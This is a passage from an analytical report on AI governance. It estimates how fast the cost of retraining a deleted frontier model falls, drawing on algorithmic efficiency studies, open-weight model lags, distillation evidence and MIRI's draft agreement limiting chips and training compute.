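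Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023. At that size, switching from LSTMs to early transformers saved a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data, known as Chinchilla scaling, saved a further 3.7. Everything else they counted saved 2.6. Altogether,

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400.

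Their unrounded total is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues had given 6,930-fold, or 2.23-fold a year, in the abstract of their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The revision roughly halved the total but lowered the yearly rate only slightly.

The two large savings are scale-dependent, meaning they grow with the amount of compute. They account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Without them, efficiency would have improved by only about 9% a year.

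The large factors are extrapolated from much smaller experiments. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP (below 10^17 for LSTMs), about five orders of magnitude short of the training runs they are supposed to explain. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that LSTMs might scale better with more careful tuning. They ran no experiments on data, left out post-training, and covered nothing invented after 2023.

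They argue that measured efficiency gains depend on the baseline. Their example is a series of ever larger transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the model for each token. The efficiency of this series grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the gap between the designs widens as the models get larger, but stays at a factor of two relative to ordinary transformers. A model that a state deletes in 2026 is already a transformer with a sensible balance of size and data, so the state can't save compute by making those changes again. Rates measured against 2012 methods are therefore a poor guide to how fast the model's retraining cost will fall.

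Even new inventions that work best at large scale may reduce the compute needed to match a deleted model by less and less. To see why, consider a graph of capability against training compute, where each step to the right multiplies compute by ten. The lines for an old and a new method start close together, but the new method's line rises more steeply. A horizontal line at the deleted model's capability crosses both, and the distance between the crossings is the saving. The saving is large for a very capable model because the lines are far apart at that scale. Once the new method is in use, however, matching the same model takes a smaller training run, so the next invention saves less if it also works best at large scale.

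Davidson (2026) illustrates the effect with made-up numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Suppose an invention cuts compute by a factor of 1.1 on runs of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 on runs of 10^25 FLOP, and the saving changes smoothly in between. Suppose also that four such inventions arrive one after another.

| Invention | Compute needed before | Saving | Compute needed after |
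|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.0 | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.4 | 7.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 3 | 7.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.0 | 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.6 | 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

Together they save a factor of about 108. If each had saved a factor of 4, the total would have been 256.

Davidson doubts that scale dependence distorts AI companies' own estimates much, because they probably compare each year's methods with the previous year's. In his example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the second model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. If it had used the 2026 methods on a run of only 10^25 FLOP, the gain would have been 2.5-fold. Matching the 2025 model with the 2026 methods would take even less compute, and if the gain keeps shrinking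 at the same rate, it would be about 2.1-fold at that scale.

So a company could truthfully report a 3.3-fold gain while the cost of replacing last year's model had only halved. These numbers are invented, but reported gains do overstate the fall in replacement cost if new methods work best at large scale. This also fits the evidence that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, fell only about 1.5-fold a year.

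### Measuring catch-up directly

Aaron Scher of MIRI took a simpler approach in December 2025. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores (5, 10, 15 and so on), he found the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. He drew a line through these models and took its slope as the catch-up rate at that score. About 80 models from 2023 to 2025 had the necessary data.

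The median line fell 16-fold a year, so the compute needed halved every three months. An average using Scher's own weights for the different scores gave nearly 60-fold a year, or a halving every two months. After considering other research, he settled on 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2-fold and 200-fold.

As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better on the tests, and used about a tenth of the training compute, which is a reduction of about 40-fold a year. But the newer model cost more to run, which offset some of the saving in training. Although it was smaller, each token cost about the same, and it used many more tokens because it reasons at length before it answers.

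Each line passes through only a handful of models, so the slopes are erratic. The line for a score of 45 falls 30,000-fold a year, while the line for 50 falls only twofold. One unusual pair of models can distort a slope this much. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold drop every month would be 5^12, or 244 million-fold, a year, but the difference mostly reflects that xAI had used a lot of compute for the result it got.

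A critic made a similar objection to Scher's estimate. The critic thought the result was largely due to two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, which had a reputation for using huge amounts of compute to make up for weak methods. That made them easy for later developers to beat. When Scher recalculated without them, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. The critic withdrew the claim, but still thought this was a significant change from removing two models.

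The critic also argued that the method was unreliable because its results ranged from 2 to 30,000. Scher replied that he had no confidence in any particular number, but that he had previously thought the rate was about threefold, and even the lower results were mostly above that. The critic agreed that threefold was too low.

They disagreed more about what the scores mean. Developers of later models may have tuned them to the benchmarks, and the test questions may have leaked into their training data. Scher accepted both as important limitations. The critic added that training compute used to be a good stand-in for total cost but no longer is, since reasoning models use much of their compute when they run. Scher answered that running costs are usually too small to stop anyone who wants to do serious harm, and cited a paper in which AI produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. His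 answer is convincing for a single attack but weaker for a government that wants to run thousands of copies of a model around the clock.

The critic's distinction is useful for a treaty even though it failed to explain the average, because compute savings depend on the starting point, as they did in the NanoGPT speedrun. If the deleted model came from a developer that relied on scale, a competitor might be able to replace it within weeks using existing methods and a fraction of the original compute.

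DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after training with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and the critic each made a testable forecast of how little compute would be needed to reach a score of 65 a year later.

| Forecaster | Central forecast | 80% range | Implied yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20-fold |
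| The critic | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 | 13-fold |

The date has passed, but nobody appears to have published the result. Checking it would require an estimate of the least compute any model used to reach the score on the same version of the index, and Scher had expected the index to change. The result might have done little to show which range was right, because any yearly fall between about 4-fold and 63-fold would have fitted both.

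### Ten times a year, and the role of data

In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI, including two more statistical studies from 2025. One of them, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, found a threefold yearly fall. The other was by Ho and colleagues and used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They modeled a score as

score = k · log(training compute) + b,

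where b stands for the quality of the software. They estimated k from 12 models in Meta's Llama series, then used it to find b for all the others. The rise in b over time gave a rate of about sixfold a year. Other methods in the same study gave 10 and 20. Scher objected that three generations of one company's models were a thin basis for k, on which everything else depended.

Ho's own best guess, which includes post-training, was 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. He said the estimate might change "depending on the day".

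| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, revised | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Mostly pretraining | 3-fold | 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 5 months |
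| Anson Ho (2026), best guess | All training | 10-fold | 4 months |
| Scher (2025), best guess | Catch-up, mostly pretraining | 20-fold | 3 months |

Ho himself found such a high rate suspicious. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10-fold a year would make the later model's training about a million times more efficient. The two designs are not different enough to explain that gain. He thinks scale-dependent improvements explain part of it and better data explains most of the rest. Developers now filter their text heavily, pay experts to write examples, and use strong models to generate more. Scale-dependent improvements also can't easily explain why capabilities improved in the past year without much growth in training compute.

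Experiments on data give smaller figures. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. The makers of a newer dataset claimed a factor of 10. Neither figure is near a million, even combined with better designs, but both cover only pretraining text. Training on examples written for the task, or on the outputs of a stronger model, can save far more compute. Ho says he isn't sure the numbers add up.

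A direct comparison suggests a lower rate. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, with about as much compute as GPT-3 from 2020, but it scores much higher on MMLU, a broad exam. Epoch AI used the scores of earlier GPT models to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b's score. The estimate implies that training became two to five times more compute-efficient each year. It relies on one pair of models and one test, but has the advantage of holding compute roughly constant.

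If better data is the main cause, retraining cost falls more slowly than the compute figures suggest. Ho believes that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data. When a developer buys better examples and then needs less compute, the figures include the saving as software progress but omit the cost of the examples. They usually also omit the compute used to generate training text with a stronger model. A state that kept its data would avoid these costs, so a treaty that also required states to delete their data would make leaving more expensive.

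A 10-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to match a frontier model is still a reasonable central estimate for the first year or so after the model appears. Direct measurements of recent models are mostly around or above this rate, but most of their known biases, such as tuning to benchmarks, suggest that the true rate is somewhat lower than measured. A slower fall is more plausible in later years, because the easy savings will be gone and methods that save more at larger scales will help less as the required compute shrinks. None of the studies follows a single frontier model long enough to show how much the fall slows.

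### The falling price of running a model

The best evidence of a slowdown with age comes from the price of using AI models. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess, and found that it fell 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question.

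This is the price a customer pays to have an existing model answer questions, not the cost of training one. It can fall even if training has not become cheaper. A provider may accept a smaller profit or use its chips more efficiently. A developer may also use extra compute to train a small model for longer, because small models are cheaper to run. The price then falls while the training cost rises.

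The two are still related, because better methods often let a smaller model do the work of a larger one, and a smaller model is usually cheaper to train as well as to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, which is slower than Roodman and Bye found. It attributes about threefold a year to better algorithms, after restricting the data to open-weight models to limit the effect of changing profit margins, and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. That is close to the lower estimates for training.

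Roodman and Bye also found that the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly the longer ago a model first reached it. When a model first reaches a score, the price of that score falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. If the rate declines steadily in between, the price drops about 350-fold in the first two years and less than fivefold in the third.

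They suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, which competition then removes. A state that trains its own model pays no such premium, so that part of the early fall in price has no counterpart in retraining. But part of the slowdown probably does carry over, because many developers look for cheaper ways to match a new capability soon after it appears, and the first model to reach it was seldom built to be economical. A formula with a constant halving time, like the one for retraining cost, would then overstate how well a deletion holds up in its first year and understate it in later years.

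### The acceleration in pretraining in 2026

All the estimates of training efficiency above rest on models released before 2026, and pretraining has since sped up, at least at OpenAI. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wants developers to use loss as a shared measure when they agree on safety standards. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training data.

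According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and newer models have losses below 0.8. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

METR analyzed the trend two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Cotra and Denain calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Reducing the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and about one at the new rate.

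How OpenAI reached the lower loss matters more for retraining a deleted model than how quickly it did so. Better methods should also reduce the compute needed to match an older model, but if OpenAI simply used much more compute, matching the older model takes no less compute than before. Loss figures alone can't settle this because they don't show how much compute went into each model.

In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues for a less dramatic reading. gw points out that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research arriving at once. On this view, OpenAI solved its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements, and then used the extra chips it had accumulated. Similarly, contestants set the first NanoGPT speedrun records by applying years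 of published work in a few months. Such a burst ends when the backlog runs out, so it would be a mistake to project the new rate far ahead.

The long flat stretch fits that account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Nearly all the progress came from post-training and from teaching models to reason. Mowshowitz also mentions doubts about the measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens in that time, the test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz still thinks the acceleration is probably real.

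Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code. Broader measures of capability have not shown the same break in trend as OpenAI's loss. METR researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how well they use long outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

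Pretraining loss misses some gains in capability, and open-weight models give a rough idea of how much. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose pretraining had reached the same loss at different dates. The later ones scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed frontier models. If it does, a state could match a deleted model's capability without matching its loss, by pretraining a weaker model and making up the difference in post-training. An equivalence test based on loss would then indicate that the deletion was still effective after the state had regained the capability.

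## DeepSeek and open-weight models: matching a frontier model without its weights

A state that retrains a model it deleted can use its own records and staff. Developers who never had the model start with much less but still tend to match frontier models within months. In the best-documented case, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests in January 2025. OpenAI had released the first o1 models, which reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the full version on 5 December.

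### V3 and R1 against o1

DeepSeek built its reasoning model, R1, on V3, a more ordinary language model it had released on 26 December 2024. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active weight for each token, that comes to

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

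The table compares the two DeepSeek models with American models of the time. GPQA Diamond consists of PhD-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam.

| Model | Released | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | October 2024 | 60% | 77% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 59% | 76% | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 75% | 84% | about 4 × 10^25 FLOP |
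| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 72% | 84% | about 4 × 10^24 FLOP |

DeepSeek measured its own scores, and Epoch AI collected the others, so differences of a point or two mean little. Anson Ho gives the compute for R1 and o1 in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). He calls the o1 figure a speculative guess, based on the assumptions that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and that the later training added little compute.

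DeepSeek nearly matched o1 about seven weeks after o1's full release and, if the guess is right, used a tenth of the compute. The seven-week gap makes DeepSeek look faster than it was, because its researchers had known since September that such a model was possible, and OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

R1 was also less useful than its scores suggest. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) acknowledges that the model could not use a search engine or a calculator and was not much better than V3 at software engineering. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. If a treaty had used exam questions to test whether models were equivalent, R1 would have counted as a replacement for o1 too early.

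DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without showing it any worked solutions. The researchers gave V3's base model problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the program gave each answer a reward r. The training method then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

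Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. Over 10,400 such steps, R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek added worked examples and further training for the final R1, partly because R1-Zero's answers mixed languages and were hard to read.

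Ho describes a similar case in biology. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made a breakthrough in predicting the shapes of proteins, and within seven months a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design had built a rival, RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard test, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the compute. Knowing that the task could be done, and roughly how, helped both followers most, and deleting the leader's weights would not have removed that knowledge.

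### What the $5.6 million leaves out

The $5.6 million often quoted as the cost of R1 is DeepSeek's figure for V3. The company multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pretraining accounted for $5.33 million of the total, teaching the model to handle long texts for $240,000, and post-training for only $10,000. On DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, all of this training would take about 57 days.

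The figure is credible for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model of V3's size and training data, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. But it leaves out most of what it takes to develop such a model:

- **Research.** DeepSeek explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments. Renting the same cluster for a full year at $2 an hour would cost about $36 million. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two other Chinese developers, spend much more on computing for experiments than for final training runs, according to Ho.
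- **Failed attempts.** The final V3 run had no serious failures, but *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) points out that DeepSeek recorded two approaches that failed early in the development of R1.
- **Staff.** Ho estimates that junior researchers at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A hundred of them would cost $10 million to $20 million a year.
- **Hardware.** A rental price covers only the hours used. A developer that can't rent chips has to buy a whole cluster.
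- **R1 itself.** DeepSeek used outputs from an R1-series model in V3's post-training, and the $10,000 can hardly include the cost of training that model.

The cost and time needed to replace a deleted model depend on what the state keeps. If it deleted a model like V3 but kept the data, code, records and cluster, it could train an equivalent in about two months for roughly $5.6 million, even without software progress. A newcomer would need tens of millions of dollars and probably a year or more of research.

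### How far open-weight models trail

DeepSeek published the weights of V3 and R1, and other Chinese companies now publish theirs too. Researchers can therefore measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. Most of the recent measurements come from Epoch AI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

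Epoch AI calculates its overall figure by taking the best open-weight model on each day and finding the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. For cyberattack skills, the main sources are AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and a newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
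|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall capability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall capability | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), overall capability | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |

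The choice of tests explains much of the difference between these estimates. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI included tests whose questions are not public and found a lag of eight months. *How far behind are open models?* similarly reports longer lags on private benchmarks (eight to ten months) than on public ones (four to six months). Epoch AI's estimate of four months would rise to six if it required the open-weight model to score higher than the closed one. Epoch AI also warns that its method may understate the gap, because leading companies don't always release their best models. The longer estimates are therefore more believable.

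The lag has no clear trend. Epoch AI's overall figure rose from three months to four, while AISI's figure for cyberattack skills fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. Neither change is larger than the differences between tests. The overall figures also predate the latest jump in frontier performance. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in spring 2026, and the best open-weight model scored about 152. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November.

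Open-weight developers have quickly followed at least one earlier jump in capability. In July, AISI cautioned that its figures couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the leap in cyberattack skills that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had made in April. By September, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had come close on one hard test. GLM-5.3 fully hijacked a program in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic results quoted by Willison (2026). Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had never succeeded.

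Models that run on a single consumer chip trail further behind the frontier. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag for models that fit on an Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming chip that costs under $2,500 and can hold about 40 billion weights in compressed form. These models were six to seven months behind on standard benchmarks and about twelve months behind in LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The longer figure is probably more accurate, since developers often tune small models to benchmarks. The lag was shrinking, because the small models' LM Arena scores were rising by 125 points a year and the frontier models' by 80.

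Open-weight developers also keep pace despite having far less compute. According to Ho, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A state retraining its own model on its original cluster would not have this disadvantage, so it could well take less time than these lags suggest.

### How distillation works, and how much followers need it

Distillation helps followers make up for some of their shortage of compute. A developer who wants to distill a stronger model, the teacher, takes these steps:

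1. Collect a large set of questions.
2. Put them to the teacher and save its answers, including its reasoning if that is visible.
3. Throw out answers that fail a check, such as a wrong result in a mathematics problem.
4. Train another model, the student, to predict the remaining answers token by token.

In the last step, the student assigns a probability q to each token that could come next. If the teacher wrote the token y, the student's loss is −log q(y), as in ordinary training. In the original form of distillation, the student also learns from the teacher's own probabilities p, and its loss is

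−Σ p(v) · log q(v),

summed over every possible token v. Suppose the teacher gives "big" 60%, "large" 30% and "huge" 10%. A student that learns from text sees only the word the teacher happened to pick, whereas a student with the probabilities learns from all three. Outsiders who use a closed model through its public service usually get only the text, so the distillation they can do is less efficient.

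Distillation doesn't need much data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. That is less than 1/3,000 of the text used to pretrain V3. Ho lists the results for several sizes of student:

| Model | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 62.1% |
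| Student with 14 billion weights | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student with 7 billion weights | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 33.8% |

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* cites DeepSeek's comparison with a model of 32 billion weights that learned by trial and error alone. That model scored only 47.0% on the AIME, so a small model clearly benefited a lot from a good teacher. But the students were Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had already pretrained, so distillation replaced only the cheaper, later part of their training.

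Ho thinks distillation can cut the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, though he describes the evidence as patchy. The students needed several times less pretraining compute than other models with the same score on GPQA Diamond, and orders of magnitude less on a mathematics benchmark. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods used to train it. Ho doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, partly because developers still have to run large-scale reinforcement learning themselves.

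Nobody outside the companies knows how much they rely on distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which could amount to 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add synthetic data to V3's pretraining, but acknowledges that some of the web pages it used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The analyst Ben Thompson, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks distillation is nearly impossible to stop because it only requires asking a model questions.

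R1-Zero is the best evidence that followers could succeed without a teacher model. It learned to reason by solving problems that an automatic checker graded, although its base model's web training data included some answers from OpenAI models. Losing every teacher would probably slow followers down and raise their costs a few times over, but it would not stop them.

### Deleting alone and deleting together

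The effect of deleting a model therefore depends on which other models survive. If a surviving teacher model of the same ability cuts the compute by a factor of four, in line with Ho's "several-fold", the equivalent model in the earlier example would need 2.5 × 10^24 operations instead of 10^25.

| | Time on 10,000 chips | Time on 500 chips | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 29 days | 19 months | $14 million |
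| With a teacher | 7 days | 5 months | $3.5 million |

If one state deletes its model while others keep comparable ones in public use, it can retrain on the terms in the second row, plus the price of the teacher model's answers. It may not need to retrain, because it can pay to use a foreign model, or download one if an equally good open-weight model exists. A state that deletes its model unilaterally therefore gives up very little for long.

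If all states delete their comparable models together, a state that later leaves the treaty has no teacher at that level, as in the first row. The best remaining teacher would be an open-weight model, probably four to eight months behind. It could still help with the easier part of the work, so the cost would fall between the two rows. States would need to delete on the same day, since a state that deleted late could first lend its model to an ally as a teacher.

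Open-weight models limit what even a joint deletion can achieve. Once people around the world have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it. AISI notes that the developer permanently loses the ability to withdraw the model, monitor how people use it or enforce its safeguards. A treaty could ban the use of published models, but inspectors would struggle to find one running on a gaming chip in somebody's home.

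So the parties would have to act quickly. Deleting a closed model within weeks of its release may remove a capability that no public model has, but if they negotiate for a year first, an open-weight equivalent will probably exist.

A government could also undermine a deletion by having its best model answer a million questions the week before and saving the answers. At about four bytes per token, the 4 billion tokens DeepSeek used for distillation would take up about 16 gigabytes, while V3's weights take up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes each. Inspectors would find a file of answers at least as hard to detect as a hidden copy of the weights. The file would be less valuable than the weights, because the government would still have to train a new model on it, but that model could learn a good deal from the deleted model's answers.

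### Wider access, and a frontier that stops moving

Where no treaty applies, a leading developer can lose its monopoly on a capability and still stay ahead. Pilz and colleagues explain this with two effects. The access effect lets more developers reach a given performance each year, while the performance effect lets each developer achieve better performance with the same money.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose developing a dangerous capability takes 100 units of effective compute, where one unit is what $1 million buys in year 0. Three developers spend $100 million, $10 million and $1 million a year on training, and each year a dollar buys ten times as much effective compute as it did the year before.

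| Year | $100 million developer | $10 million developer | $1 million developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 units | 10 units | 1 unit |
| 1 | 1,000 units | 100 units | 10 units |
| 2 | 10,000 units | 1,000 units | 100 units |

The smallest developer gains the dangerous capability in year 2, when the largest is already a hundred times further ahead. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will usually discover dangerous capabilities first. These developers would have some time to warn others and build defenses before the capabilities spread, for example by using their stronger models to find and fix software flaws. AISI says the lag of open-weight models gives defenders a similar window.

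The leader's advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so smaller developers have caught up and a better program would be of little use. A treaty that froze the frontier would impose a ceiling on developers who obeyed it, but the cost of reaching any given level of performance would keep falling unless the treaty also limited chips and research.

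Suppose the parties delete the leader's model in year 0 and forbid anyone to exceed 50 units of effective compute. Breaking the rule to regain the deleted capability costs $100 million in year 0, $10 million in year 1 and $1 million in year 2. A developer that reached 100 units in year 2 would have twice as much effective compute as any compliant rival, whereas without the treaty it would be no threat to a leader with 10,000. Because the deleted capability remains the most dangerous one available, the reward for cheating does not shrink as the cost falls. More states and companies can also afford to cheat each year, and inspectors have to watch all of them.

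A freeze does give defenders a fixed threat to prepare for. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 for each of six versions. Browser makers can respond by delivering fixes faster, and that defense should keep working if attackers' models stop improving. After enough years of such repairs, a retrained model might have few easy targets left, which would reduce the reward for cheating.

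That is much less likely where attack is inherently easier than defense. Pilz and colleagues give biotechnology as a possible example, and think even a superior model might not provide protection there. Defenders could then do little with the extra years, and the deletion would protect people only while retraining stayed expensive.

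## MIRI's draft agreement: limits on chips and research

A treaty that relies on deletion also has to slow the fall in retraining cost. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft agreement that would limit chips and research. They aim to prevent artificial superintelligence (AI that is better than humans at all cognitive tasks), for decades if necessary. The draft doesn't require anyone to delete a model, but it contains most of the supporting rules that a deletion clause would need.

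### Limits on training and chips

The United States and China would lead a coalition of states through an Executive Council in which each has a veto. A technical body would carry out the inspections. The rules for a training run depend on how much compute it uses:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without a report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if the developer submits its code and data, uses only methods on an approved list, and gets written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
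| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The technical body could make exceptions, for example for self-driving cars or medical technology. The cap of 10^24 FLOP is less than a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3, so a state that had deleted a model like V3 could not legally retrain it with 2024 methods.

Inspectors can't watch every computer, so the draft would require only clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be at declared sites, within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that, under optimistic assumptions, these chips would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The owner of a permitted, unmonitored cluster could therefore exceed the cap, but only slowly.

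At the declared sites, inspectors would check that operators use the chips to run existing models and not to train large new ones. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so the technical body could limit connection speeds. If it couldn't verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

The draft also lets the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. More chips would help a secret project even if everyone else obeyed the cap. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) mathematically models this problem for two rival countries that pause AI development. As computing power grows during the pause, a country that cheats needs less time to reach the frontier at which development paused, and its rival has less time to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation can last until month 18.9. Verified safety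 research by both sides extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but they illustrate why a treaty that freezes training while letting chip stocks grow might not last.

MIRI's cap is low compared with those in other proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and finds that four, including MIRI's, name a cap on training compute. Of the other three, one sets it at 10^25 FLOP and two at 10^27. A cap of 10^27 would do little to keep a deleted model from being retrained. Under that cap, a state could delete a model like OpenAI's o1, which may have taken about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and retrain it as soon as it got a licence.

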